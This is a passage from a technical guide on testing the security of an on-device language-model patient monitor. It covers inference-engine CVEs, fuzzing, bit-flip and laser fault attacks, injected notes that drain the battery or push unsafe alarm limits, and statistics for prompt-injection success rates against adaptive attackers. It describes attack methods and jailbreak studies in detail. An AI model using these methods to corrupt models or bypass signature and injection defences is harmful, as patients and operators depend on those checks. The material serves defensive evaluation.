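A valid signature shows that the maker approved a file, but the file can still be unsafe. For example, a maker can unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor that appears only after compression.

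### Returning to an older version

An old release keeps its valid signature after the maker finds a flaw in it, so an attacker can install that release and exploit the flaw unless the device also checks the version number. The usual defence is a counter in protected hardware that can only go up. The device refuses any release numbered below the counter. A counter in ordinary storage is much weaker, because an attacker can restore an old copy of the whole storage chip, including the counter.

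The evaluator should try to install an old release by every available route, including the network, a USB port, recovery mode and writing directly to the storage chip. They should also try an old model with current firmware, since some devices prevent downgrades only for firmware. Another useful test is to cut the power at several points during an update and check which version the device starts.

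If a new release writes bad summaries, hospital staff may want the previous one back immediately, but rollback protection blocks it. The maker can re-sign the old model under a new version number, provided this doesn't bring back a known vulnerability. The evaluator should ask the maker to demonstrate this procedure, because a maker that hasn't tested one may be tempted to leave the version check off.

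### How a malformed file corrupts memory

A model file begins with a description of its contents, including the dimensions of each tensor, or block of numbers. The inference software multiplies these dimensions to work out how much memory to reserve. If the result is too large for the variable that stores it, it wraps round to a small value.

Suppose a program can count only to 999, then starts again from 0, and a file declares 40 rows of 26 bytes. The program needs 1,040 bytes but calculates 40. It reserves 40 bytes, copies in all 1,040 and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The program usually crashes, but if an attacker controls the bytes written there, it may run the attacker's code.

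A file can also pass a format check and still be dangerous. Keys and Yuen point out in *AI Security at Scale* that the values in a file may each be valid on their own but unsafe in combination. For example, one part of the file may refer to row 120 of a table that has only 100 rows.

Such errors have been hard to remove from the llama.cpp loader. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an overflow that became public in July 2025. The fix missed some places in the same source file, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), and the developers had to fix it again. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the software could calculate a size of 4 MB for a tensor that needed exabytes. The tokenizer's vocabulary also comes from the model file, and OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes an overflow in the code that loads it.

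Other engines have had similar problems. NVD's *CVE-2025-54949* and GitLab's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) describe flaws in ExecuTorch, an engine for phones and embedded devices. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-6839* describes one in Samsung's engine ONE. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026) reports that TensorRT, NVIDIA's engine for its own chips, had a flaw in reading ONNX model files that let attackers run code, and that NVIDIA has updated the engine.

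Attackers can exploit some flaws without a malicious model file. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, five of which were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. The two most severe affect its optional web server, and only if the operator has configured the server to unload the model when idle. A request that arrives at the wrong moment makes the server use memory it has already released. The researchers found the same kind of error in sample code that many Android apps had copied, and used it to run their own code with an app's permissions. The developers have replaced the sample, but Tokarev and Itach consider the replacement only a partial fix.

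Another optional part of llama.cpp, the RPC server, lets computers share the model's calculations over a network. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) rates a flaw in it at 9.3 out of 10. The monitor needs neither server, so its maker should leave both out of the build.

| Identifier | Software and possible effect | Fix | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49847 | llama.cpp: a malicious vocabulary corrupts memory | Build b5662 | OSV |
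| CVE-2025-53630 | llama.cpp: the loader reads and writes outside its memory | Commit 26a48ad, which was incomplete | OSV |
| CVE-2026-27940 | llama.cpp: the loader writes at least 528 bytes too many | Build b8146 | NVD |
| CVE-2026-33298 | llama.cpp: a false tensor size may let an attacker run code | Build b7824 | GCVE |
| CVE-2026-43629 | llama.cpp: a saved conversation state corrupts memory | None in build b9445 | Tokarev and Itach |
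| CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | llama.cpp web server: a badly timed request crashes it or may give an attacker control | None in build b9445; the researchers published patches | Tokarev and Itach |
| CVE-2026-137567 | llama.cpp RPC server: a network attacker crashes it or runs code | Build b12658 | ThreatRoundup |
| CVE-2025-54949 | ExecuTorch: loading a model may run an attacker's code | Commit ede8249 | NVD |
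| CVE-2025-54951 | ExecuTorch: loading a model crashes it or may run code | Commit cea9b23 | GitLab |
| CVE-2026-6839 | Samsung ONE: malformed text data causes access outside its memory | Version 1.30.0 | releasealert.dev |

The evaluator should look up the exact build on the device in vulnerability records, but these can be wrong. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) lists builds up to b9058 as affected, but Tokarev and Itach found the flaw in b9445, so an evaluator who relied on the listed range would have passed a vulnerable build. On any device that saves its key-value cache to storage, an attacker who can write to the cache folder could use this flaw to corrupt the model's weights in memory.

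Checking a model file's signature before the loader opens it blocks most attacks that use malformed models. To confirm that the check comes first, the evaluator gives the monitor an unsigned, malformed file and reads the log, which should show that the signature check rejected the file before the loader ran. If the loader crashes instead, the check comes too late.

### Fuzz testing the loader and tokenizer

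Fuzz testing feeds a program many malformed inputs to see whether it fails. A tool called a fuzzer produces these inputs by making small changes to valid files. It records which parts of the program each input reaches, then makes further changes to the inputs that reach new parts. A memory checker runs alongside and reports any access outside the memory the program has reserved, even if it doesn't cause a crash.

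Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) spent nine engineer-weeks reviewing ExecuTorch and reported 42 findings, eight of them high-severity, in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*. Fuzzing contributed to 23 of the findings, including infinite loops and unlimited memory use, even though the project already had its own fuzz tests. The reviewers advise against using ExecuTorch to load models from untrusted sources, and are convinced that more high-severity flaws remain. They didn't examine several accelerator components in depth, including those for Arm and Qualcomm chips, so device makers can't rely on the review for those components.

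A build setting can turn off some of ExecuTorch's checks on model files. The evaluator should therefore record the build settings of the inference software as well as its version.

The monitor's full model is too large for fuzzing. If it takes five seconds to load, one monitor can test 17,280 files a day. A tiny model in the same format has the same kind of header, and a workstation that loads 1,000 tiny models per second can test 86.4 million a day. The evaluator then repeats every failure on the monitor. If the monitor has a 32-bit processor, the workstation should run a 32-bit build too. *Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers* (2026), an unconfirmed advisory on oss-security, reports weaknesses that affect only 32-bit systems.

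The fuzzer needs a separate test for each part that reads outside data:

- the loaders for the model, adapter and saved conversations
- the tokenizer, with very long words, invalid characters and text that imitates marker tokens
- the code that fills in the prompt template
- the application code that reads the model's tool requests.

The code that processes the model's output is easy to overlook because its input comes from the maker's own model, but an outsider can influence that input through a planted note. Templates should also be tested because some engines run them as small programs. In its 2026 reference list, *The Illusion of Local Privacy* cites CVE-2026-5760, a flaw that could let a malicious template run code in the server engine SGLang.

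Some failures occur with valid input. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) varied the timing of simultaneous requests to two server engines and found 15 vulnerabilities, including hangs and cases where one request corrupted another's output. The monitor handles fewer requests than a server, but a nurse may type a question while it is writing a summary. The evaluator should send overlapping requests about two invented patients and check whether details of one appear in the answer about the other. The evaluator also has to compare answers with those from a normal run, because engine bugs can cause silent errors as well as crashes (*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, 2025).

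A fuzz test that finds nothing may be a poor test. To check, the evaluator can run it on a llama.cpp build older than b8146 and see whether it finds CVE-2026-27940. The report should give the running time, the number of inputs, the share of the code they reached and any parts excluded from the test. Root Cause, an undated analysis of the RPC server, notes that none of llama.cpp's public fuzz tests covered that component.

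Fuzzing won't find every flaw, so the inference software should run in its own process with as few permissions as possible. The evaluator can replace the software with a test program that has the same permissions and use it to try to change an alarm limit, read another patient's record and open a network connection. The monitor should block all three attempts.

### Bit flips in a 4-bit model

Fault injection changes values while the device is running, so checking the stored model file may not reveal it. One well-known method, Rowhammer, needs only a program on the device. The program repeatedly reads some rows of a memory chip, which can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit flips.

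In the earlier quantization example, the monitor stores a weight of 0.3 as the number 11, or 1011 in binary. Changing one of the four bits turns the weight into 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 or −0.5. Even the smallest of these changes is a third of the original value, whereas changing the lowest bit of a weight of 0.34 in a common 16-bit format alters it by about 0.0002. A single flip can therefore matter more in a 4-bit weight than in a 16-bit one, as Huang and colleagues argue.

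But the worst bit flip does far more damage to a 16-bit number than to a 4-bit one. Flipping the highest bit of the 16-bit number's exponent, the part that sets its magnitude, turns 0.34 into about 22,000. A 4-bit weight in the example always stays between −0.8 and 0.7, which helps a compressed model survive random errors.

Compressed models still contain some 16-bit numbers, including the scale for each group of weights. Flipping one bit can change a scale from 0.1 to about 6,500, which increases every weight in the group by the same factor. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) found that a quantized network's vulnerability is concentrated in its few high-precision numbers. The paper's attack didn't require the model file, and on a real system it brought the median accuracy of all ten neural networks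 tested to within 2.2% of random guessing.

They also simulated memory in which only one bit in 100 million can flip. Their attack succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks always failed. The monitor's model takes up 12 billion bits, so about 120 of them could flip in such memory. An attacker who needs one particular bit is very unlikely to find it among those 120. The new attack can work with any bit, which probably explains why it did better than the earlier ones.

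Language models can fail after very few bit flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports breaking both floating-point and integer-quantized models with one flip, and cites an earlier attack that needed 3 to 10 flips in 8-bit models. *TFL* (2026) cites PrisonBreak, a jailbreak that needs fewer than 25 flips. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) makes some models generate text endlessly, but it targets mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These attacks still aren't easy, because the attacker has to change the right bits on a particular memory chip. The single-bit attack on GGUF models in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) assumes that the attacker can already run a program on the victim's computer.

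### Laser and voltage attacks

Earlier work on physical attacks used much smaller systems. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) opened a microcontroller and aimed a laser at its flash memory while the chip read a number from it. They could set any chosen bit to 1, or two bits at once with two lasers, but they couldn't change a 1 to a 0. The stored data stayed intact, so a later check of the storage would not have detected the attack. The chip was running simple test code rather than a neural network.

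In the same paper, Dumont and colleagues review attacks on neural networks. In one simulation, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut an 8-bit image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. An earlier team aimed a laser at the code for a network's activation functions, which compute each neuron's output. The team's simulations suggested that making the network wrong half the time could require faults in up to 40% of the neurons in a layer.

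Briefly disturbing a chip's power supply or clock is a cheaper but less precise way to inject faults than using a laser. Attackers have used fault injection to get past PIN checks and secure boot. On the monitor, bypassing a check is probably a better use of the equipment than changing individual weights, because an attacker who makes the device skip one signature check can replace the whole model. A specialist laboratory should therefore target the signature and version checks first.

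Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and a regular checksum of the weights in memory can catch changes that error correction misses. The evaluator can test both without a laser by using a special build that flips chosen bits. If the evaluator flips 100 bits in the weights and 100 in the scales, one at a time, a checksum that runs every ten minutes should detect all 200 flips, each within ten minutes. At 20 seconds per answer, the monitor could produce 30 answers before the checksum detects a flip. Running the checksum more often shortens that period but uses more power. The evaluator should also run a Rowhammer test on the actual board, because memory chips differ in how easily their bits flip.

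### Inputs that force long outputs

An attacker may be able to overload the model just by planting a note that contains a request for an endless list. Continuous generation alone would drain the monitor's 54,000-joule battery in three hours. If the screen, sensors and other electronics draw another 5 watts, the battery would last an hour and a half.

The limit of 200 tokens per answer stops one answer from running on, but an attacker can still empty the battery with 540 answers of 100 joules each. Tool use can also bypass the limit. If one request leads to ten tool calls and the model generates 200 tokens before each, the request takes 200 seconds and uses 1,000 joules.

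The maker therefore needs one limit on the whole request and another on total use. On battery power, a limit of 30 answers an hour would hold the model to 3,000 joules an hour, less than 6% of the battery. A busy nurse might reach that limit, so the monitor could lift the limit while plugged in. The monitor could also switch the model off when the battery falls to 30%, which would leave 16,200 joules, or 54 minutes of monitoring at 5 watts.

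To test these limits, the evaluator sends the longest permitted notes, planted requests for long answers and requests that trigger repeated tool calls, and measures the tokens, time, memory and energy each input uses. The evaluator should also use a test build in which the model never produces its end-of-answer token, to confirm that ordinary code stops the output. They then run the battery down and check that the model switches off at 30% while the alarms keep working.

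### Keeping the alarms on time

Nurses may get no warning of a late alarm, though they get some warning of an empty battery. If the alarm software shared a queue with the model, one answer could delay an alarm by 20 seconds, and three could delay it by a minute. Even with separate queues, the model can slow the alarms by taking up the processor or memory, or by heating the chip until it slows down. If memory runs out, the operating system may shut down the alarm software to free some.

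The most dependable defence is to run the alarms on a separate small processor with its own memory and reserved power. That processor can send readings to the model, but accepts only alarm-limit proposals that have passed the range check and that a nurse has confirmed. A cheaper design runs the alarms and the model on one chip and reserves a processor core and some memory for the alarms. This can work, but it needs more testing because they still share parts of the chip.

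The evaluator feeds the monitor a simulated drop in oxygen and uses separate equipment to time how long the alarm takes to sound. They repeat this with the model idle, then under each of these conditions:

- the model generates answers continuously at the maximum length
- the model processes the longest permitted notes
- the inference software uses all the memory it can get
- the inference software hangs, crashes or restarts
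- the chip is hot and the battery is almost empty.

Suppose the alarm has to sound within five seconds. With the model idle, the slowest of 100 alarms takes 2.1 seconds. With the model saturated, the average is 2.4 seconds, but one alarm takes 9.8 seconds, so the monitor fails because the limit applies to every alarm. If the log shows that the slow alarm came while the inference software was allocating memory, the maker can reserve memory for the alarms in advance. The evaluator then repeats all the tests.

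## Choosing sample sizes and pass marks

In the test of the monitor's alarm-limit tool, 4 of 200 planted instructions (2%) led to a dangerous proposal that reached the nurse. To accept or reject the product, an assessor also needs to know what the evaluator counted, how far the 2% could be from the true rate, and what limit the maker set before the test.

### What an attack success rate measures

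An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is an estimate of how often future attacks will succeed, which the evaluator can't observe directly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities. The evaluator therefore has to define the terms in advance. For the alarm-limit tool, the definitions might be:

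- **Attempt:** one new text, delivered once by one route to a monitor with no earlier conversation in memory. A whole conversation counts as one attempt.
- **Success:** a proposal below 90% appears on the nurse's screen, although nothing genuine in the record justifies it and the model doesn't make it without the planted text.
- **Population:** attacks that an outside writer could prepare with a copy of the public base model and a description of the monitor's defences.

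The population of attacks is the hardest to define, because nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from. The evaluator can at least record who wrote the test attacks, what they knew and how long they had.

Some studies give an attack many tries and count it as successful if any of them works. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method had 392 tries per harmful request and its rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The team also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, and 83% succeeded at least once in 50 tries at a high temperature. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one try each, though it used a different judge. Many of the requests were not harmful. Only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly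 broke the policy it was meant to test.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if every try works. Over five tries, an attack that works half the time would score 97% under the lenient rule, which requires only one success, and 3% under the strict one. The lenient rule suits the monitor better because one success can hurt a patient, but the report has to give the number of tries.

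Single-message and multi-turn attacks also need separate success rates. VentureBeat reports that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 by the testing company Promptfoo succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

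(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that refused all ten harmful prompts in the study by Huang, Li and colleagues could still comply with about a quarter of similar prompts, because the 95% upper confidence limit on its compliance rate is about 26%. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 attempts, all refused. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same limit.

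| Attempts | Successes | 95% upper limit | Time on one monitor, at 20 seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 3 minutes |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 20 minutes |
| 299 | 0 | 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 473 | 1 | 1% | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| 628 | 2 | 1% | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% | 16 hours 38 minutes |

For the 4 successes in 200 attempts, the same method gives an upper limit of 4.5%. The maker can claim that fewer than 4.5% of such attacks reach the nurse, but not that only 2% do.

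The usual textbook error bar, based on the normal distribution, has zero width when there are no successes, which wrongly suggests certainty. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that intervals of this kind, meant to be 95%, contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact method, used for the table, too cautious, but that caution is acceptable for a safety limit. Small tests give wide ranges whatever the method. With the 50 prompts that Gungor and colleagues used in some of their tests, a measured rate of 50% has a Wilson interval of 37% to 63%.

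A strict test also fails good products. If the monitor's true rate were 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, a test that allows no successes in 299 attempts would still fail it 78% of the time. The maker may then be tempted to retest the unchanged product with new attacks. A product with a true rate of 1% passes about one such test in 20, so it is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 tests. The plan should therefore fix the number of attempts and permitted successes in advance, and the report should include every run.

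### When an attacker can try again

A low success rate per attempt may still be too high. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing this would take 5,841 attempts without a success, or more than 32 hours on one monitor.

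The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If 2% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, an attacker who repeated one attack 100 times would have only a 2% chance of success. Actual results usually fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have given 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

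Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how much the chance varies between harmful requests and use this to predict the result of a longer attack:

rate after N attempts = 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) × (n / N)^α

The exponent α comes from the test data. If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. The team used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for a persistent attacker.

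A curve showing how attack success grows with repeated samples may not apply to injections if it was measured on plain harmful requests. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success grew slowly with repeated samples when there was no injection, but could grow exponentially when there was one.

### Repeated runs, related prompts and leaked tests

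The monitor runs at temperature 0, so sending it the same text with the same record 300 times counts as one trial. At higher temperatures, repeated runs show how reliably one attack works but reveal little about other attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature hardly changed the average success rate of a single try, except at the highest settings. However, higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success, which raised the share that succeeded at least once over many tries. If the home assistant uses a temperature above 0, the evaluator should run each attack several times at the shipped setting and report the average success rate and the share of attacks that worked at least once.

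Attacks that share a template also count as fewer independent trials. A common correction is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of attacks per template and r is the correlation between their results. Suppose 200 attacks are made up of ten versions of each of 20 templates, and r is 0.5. The effective number is then about 36, and the upper limit for zero successes rises from 1.5% to 8%. If no attack succeeds, r can't be estimated from the results, so the cautious choice is to count only the 20 templates, which gives a limit of 14%. For tests with some successes, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that allows a different success rate for each group, because the usual error-bar correction for groups is also unreliable in small tests.

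Test prompts lose their value once they, or close copies, have been used in training. The publisher of the base model may have trained it on public jailbreak collections. The maker can cause the same problem by adjusting the system prompt until every attack in its own test set fails. Anthropic reports that its alignment tests for its Claude Opus 5 model use prompts, tools and detailed scenarios that differ from those in training, except where marked. The monitor's maker could have an outside tester keep half of the attacks secret until the build is final. If the monitor resists 98 of 100 familiar attacks but only 85 of 100 secret ones of similar difficulty, the maker should rely on the second result.

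### Correcting the errors of an automated judge

Ordinary code can score alarm-limit proposals because they contain a number. Deciding whether a summary is misleading takes judgement, so an evaluator with hundreds of summaries may use another language model to score them.

Suppose the evaluator plants instructions in 1,000 records and the judge flags 120 summaries, or 12%, as misleading. Clinicians have also read 300 summaries from earlier rounds of the same test. The judge flagged 90 of the 100 that they found misleading and 10 of the 200 that they found sound. Its true positive rate is therefore 90% and its false positive rate 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction:

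true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the monitor, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. This figure is also uncertain because the hand-checked sample is small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the confidence interval, which here runs from 3.6% to 12.1%. About two thirds of the variance comes from the estimate of false positives, so having clinicians check more sound summaries would narrow the interval more than running more attacks.

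This judge can't support a pass mark of 1% on its own, because it would flag about 6% of summaries even if only 1% were misleading. Clinicians would need to read every flagged summary and a random sample of the rest. Weaker judges are even less suitable because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the correction becomes unstable as the two rates in the denominator get closer together.

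Published success rates may contain large errors of this kind. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers checked 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four open models. They rated only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of outputs. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction, because it produced many outputs and each could be a false positive. The study didn't check outputs that the first judge had passed, so it can't show how many successful attacks that judge missed.

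A judge's raw scores can be misleading even when it agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that for many agreement measures, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. The judge's errors can also differ between products. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Jaiswal and colleagues had people check some of their judge's decisions and used the corrections to improve its instructions. An evaluator should also measure the judge's remaining error on each build.

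### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

All these limits rest on the assumption that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by studying the defence and using each failure to change the next attempt. The attempts are then no longer independent, and they come from a population that the attacker chooses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences would fit easily on a device, because one only marks certain text with special tokens and the other only repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated search for better wording raised the rate to over 95%.

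The most relevant evidence for small models comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the strongest attack against each defence succeeded on average 21.7% of the time among fixed attacks and 41.8% among adaptive ones. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which it had selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap. The team's own defence, trained on varied attacks, kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks below 10%.

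The gap also varies between defences, so an evaluator can't correct a result from a fixed set of attacks by adding a standard margin. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 15.9% to 80.6% against one defence, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against another.

Even a very large test can only limit the estimated success rate for attacks like those it included. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant, and all failed. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.05% for similar attempts, but Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

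Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for comparing builds and finding faults with little effort. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) recommends using both existing and adaptive attacks, since an attacker needs only one that works. The report should give the two results separately, because a combined rate could hide a handful of successful adaptive attacks among hundreds of easy ones.

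### Where a pass mark comes from

Neither the AI Act nor any finished standard sets a maximum success rate for attacks, so the maker has to defend its own pass mark. There are four main kinds of pass mark, and the alarm-limit tool illustrates the weaknesses of each.

**A rate threshold** can be based on the harm the maker is willing to accept. Suppose the maker expects 50 planted instructions a year across all its monitors and accepts one dangerous proposal reaching a nurse every ten years. The threshold is then one success in 500 attempts, or 0.2%, and testers need 1,497 attempts without a success to show that a tool meets it. The tool here fails because the upper limit on its rate is 4.5%. The threshold is easy to check, but the 50 attacks a year are a guess, and anyone who finds a text that works can use it more often. Testers can also lower the measured rate by adding weak attacks. Adding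 200 that never succeed would cut this tool's rate from 2% to 1%, so the threshold should apply separately to each route and type of attack.

**A comparison with the previous version** does not require an absolute pass mark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Claude versions. For the alarm-limit tool, suppose a new release has 12 new failures and 8 removed among 200 attacks, as in the earlier comparison of 16-bit and 4-bit builds. The failure rate rises by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +6. If the maker allows a rise of at most 5 points, the release does not yet pass, because the interval extends above that limit. It would pass with about 430 attacks if the results kept the same proportions.

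A new version can pass this comparison and still be dangerous if the old version was dangerous. A first release has no earlier version to compare with. Small declines also accumulate, so five successive releases that are each 2 points worse than the last add up to a 10-point decline. Attacks developed against the old version may make the new one look safer than it is, so testers should adapt their attacks to both.

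**A time budget for skilled testers** accounts for adaptation. The maker could give two testers ten working days, a copy of the model and a full description of the defences, and pass the tool only if they never get a dangerous proposal onto the nurse's screen. In ten eight-hour days, the testers can make 14,400 attempts on one monitor and many more on a workstation. Ordinary planted texts have already succeeded four times, so the present tool would almost certainly fail. But the result depends heavily on who the testers are, and a different pair might succeed on the eleventh day. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken by a day of computing on ordinary hardware. The evaluator should therefore report the testers' experience, their tools and the time to each success.

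In a **design argument**, the maker tries to show that a successful attack on the model does no serious harm. If the maker narrows the permitted range to 90–95%, no proposal below 90% can reach the nurse, and the maker can confirm this by repeating the test of the application code. Some experimental evidence supports relying on ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter in the application code let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

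The argument covers only harms that someone has thought of. A limit of 90% may be too low for a patient whose doctor set it at 94%, and a misleading summary could still persuade a nurse to lower the limit by hand.

For the alarm-limit tool, the design argument should be the main pass mark because it doesn't depend on predicting attacks. Skilled testers should then try to defeat it, and the attack success rate can show whether later versions are getting worse. The maker could submit this statement: "The code accepts no limit below 90% or below the one a doctor has set, and two named testers with ten days and a copy of the model could not get a lower limit onto the screen." An assessor can check both parts and reject the tool if either is false. The summaries have no equivalent of the range check, so their pass mark has to rely more on measured rates and skilled testers.

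## Writing the results up against AI security standards

By the end of testing, the monitor's maker has logs, success rates and pass marks it chose itself. An assessor also needs to know why the maker ran each test and what it did about the result. Two European documents set out how to record this. EN 304 223 is finished, but following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282 for that purpose.

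### What EN 304 223 requires of a device maker

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually known as EN 304 223, contains 13 principles covering five phases of a system's life: design (four principles), development (five), deployment (one), maintenance (two) and end of life (one). Each principle has several numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

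The duties depend on a company's role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy or maintain one within their infrastructure. The monitor's maker is a developer because it tuned the model, and so is the home assistant's maker, because it built a system around the public model. A hospital that runs the monitors is probably a system operator, so it would have to do its own testing before use, with the maker's support.

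These provisions matter most to a device maker:

| Provision | Status | What the maker has to do | Evidence for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Requirement | Manage the risk from functions that the product doesn't need | A list of unused functions, and a test that each one stays off |
| 5.2.3-3 | Requirement | Re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use | Results for the public model and for the tuned 4-bit build |
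| 5.2.4-1.2 | Requirement | Release hashes of the model components it makes available to others | Hashes of the model file, adapter and prompt template |
| 5.2.5-1 | Requirement | Test the product in a security assessment before release | The test plan, logs and results |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Recommendation | Use independent testers with relevant skills | The testers' names, employers and experience |
| 5.2.5-4 | Recommendation | Check that outputs don't let users reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data | The system prompt, imitation and invented-patient tests |
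| 5.2.5-4.1 | Recommendation | Check that outputs don't give users unintended influence over the system | The injection tests on the alarm-limit tool |

The provision on re-running evaluations doesn't specify which build to test, so a maker could meet it by repeating the publisher's tests on the 16-bit model. Those results could be badly wrong for the 4-bit model in the monitor. The maker should run the evaluation on both models and record the hash of each model file beside its results.

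The standard's example of unneeded functions is a model that handles several kinds of input in a product that uses only one. If the monitor's base model could also read images, an attacker might find a way to send it an image. The maker could remove the image component, which would also save memory, or show that the application rejects images before they reach the model.

Some less obvious provisions also require the monitor's maker to limit the model's permissions on other systems to those it needs and, if human oversight is one of the controls, to support it with technical measures. For the nurse's confirmation step, the monitor could show the current readings and the old limit beside the proposed one, since a confirmation button alone would be weak evidence of that support.

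EN 304 223 does not set pass marks. ETSI describes the companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. According to Wired-Gov, the companion was still in development when ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223 in January, so the maker should check for a published version before writing the file. If there is none, assessors could reasonably expect different evidence for the same provision, and the file should explain why the maker considers its evidence sufficient.

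### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

The letters EN show that a document is a European standard, but only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity under EU law, once the Official Journal cites them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. ETSI produced EN 304 223 outside that request, and the standard lists the AI Act only as background reading. A maker can cite compliance with EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice, but not as grounds for claiming that a product meets Article 15 of the Act.

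Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first citation of a harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning the maker's procedures and responsibilities, so following it doesn't show that a particular monitor resists attacks.

### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

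CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, is for high-risk systems, but makers of other products can use it too. It starts with the product's circumstances, moves on to its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then covers measures, tests and documentation. An assessor should be able to trace any test result back to the harm that made the test necessary.

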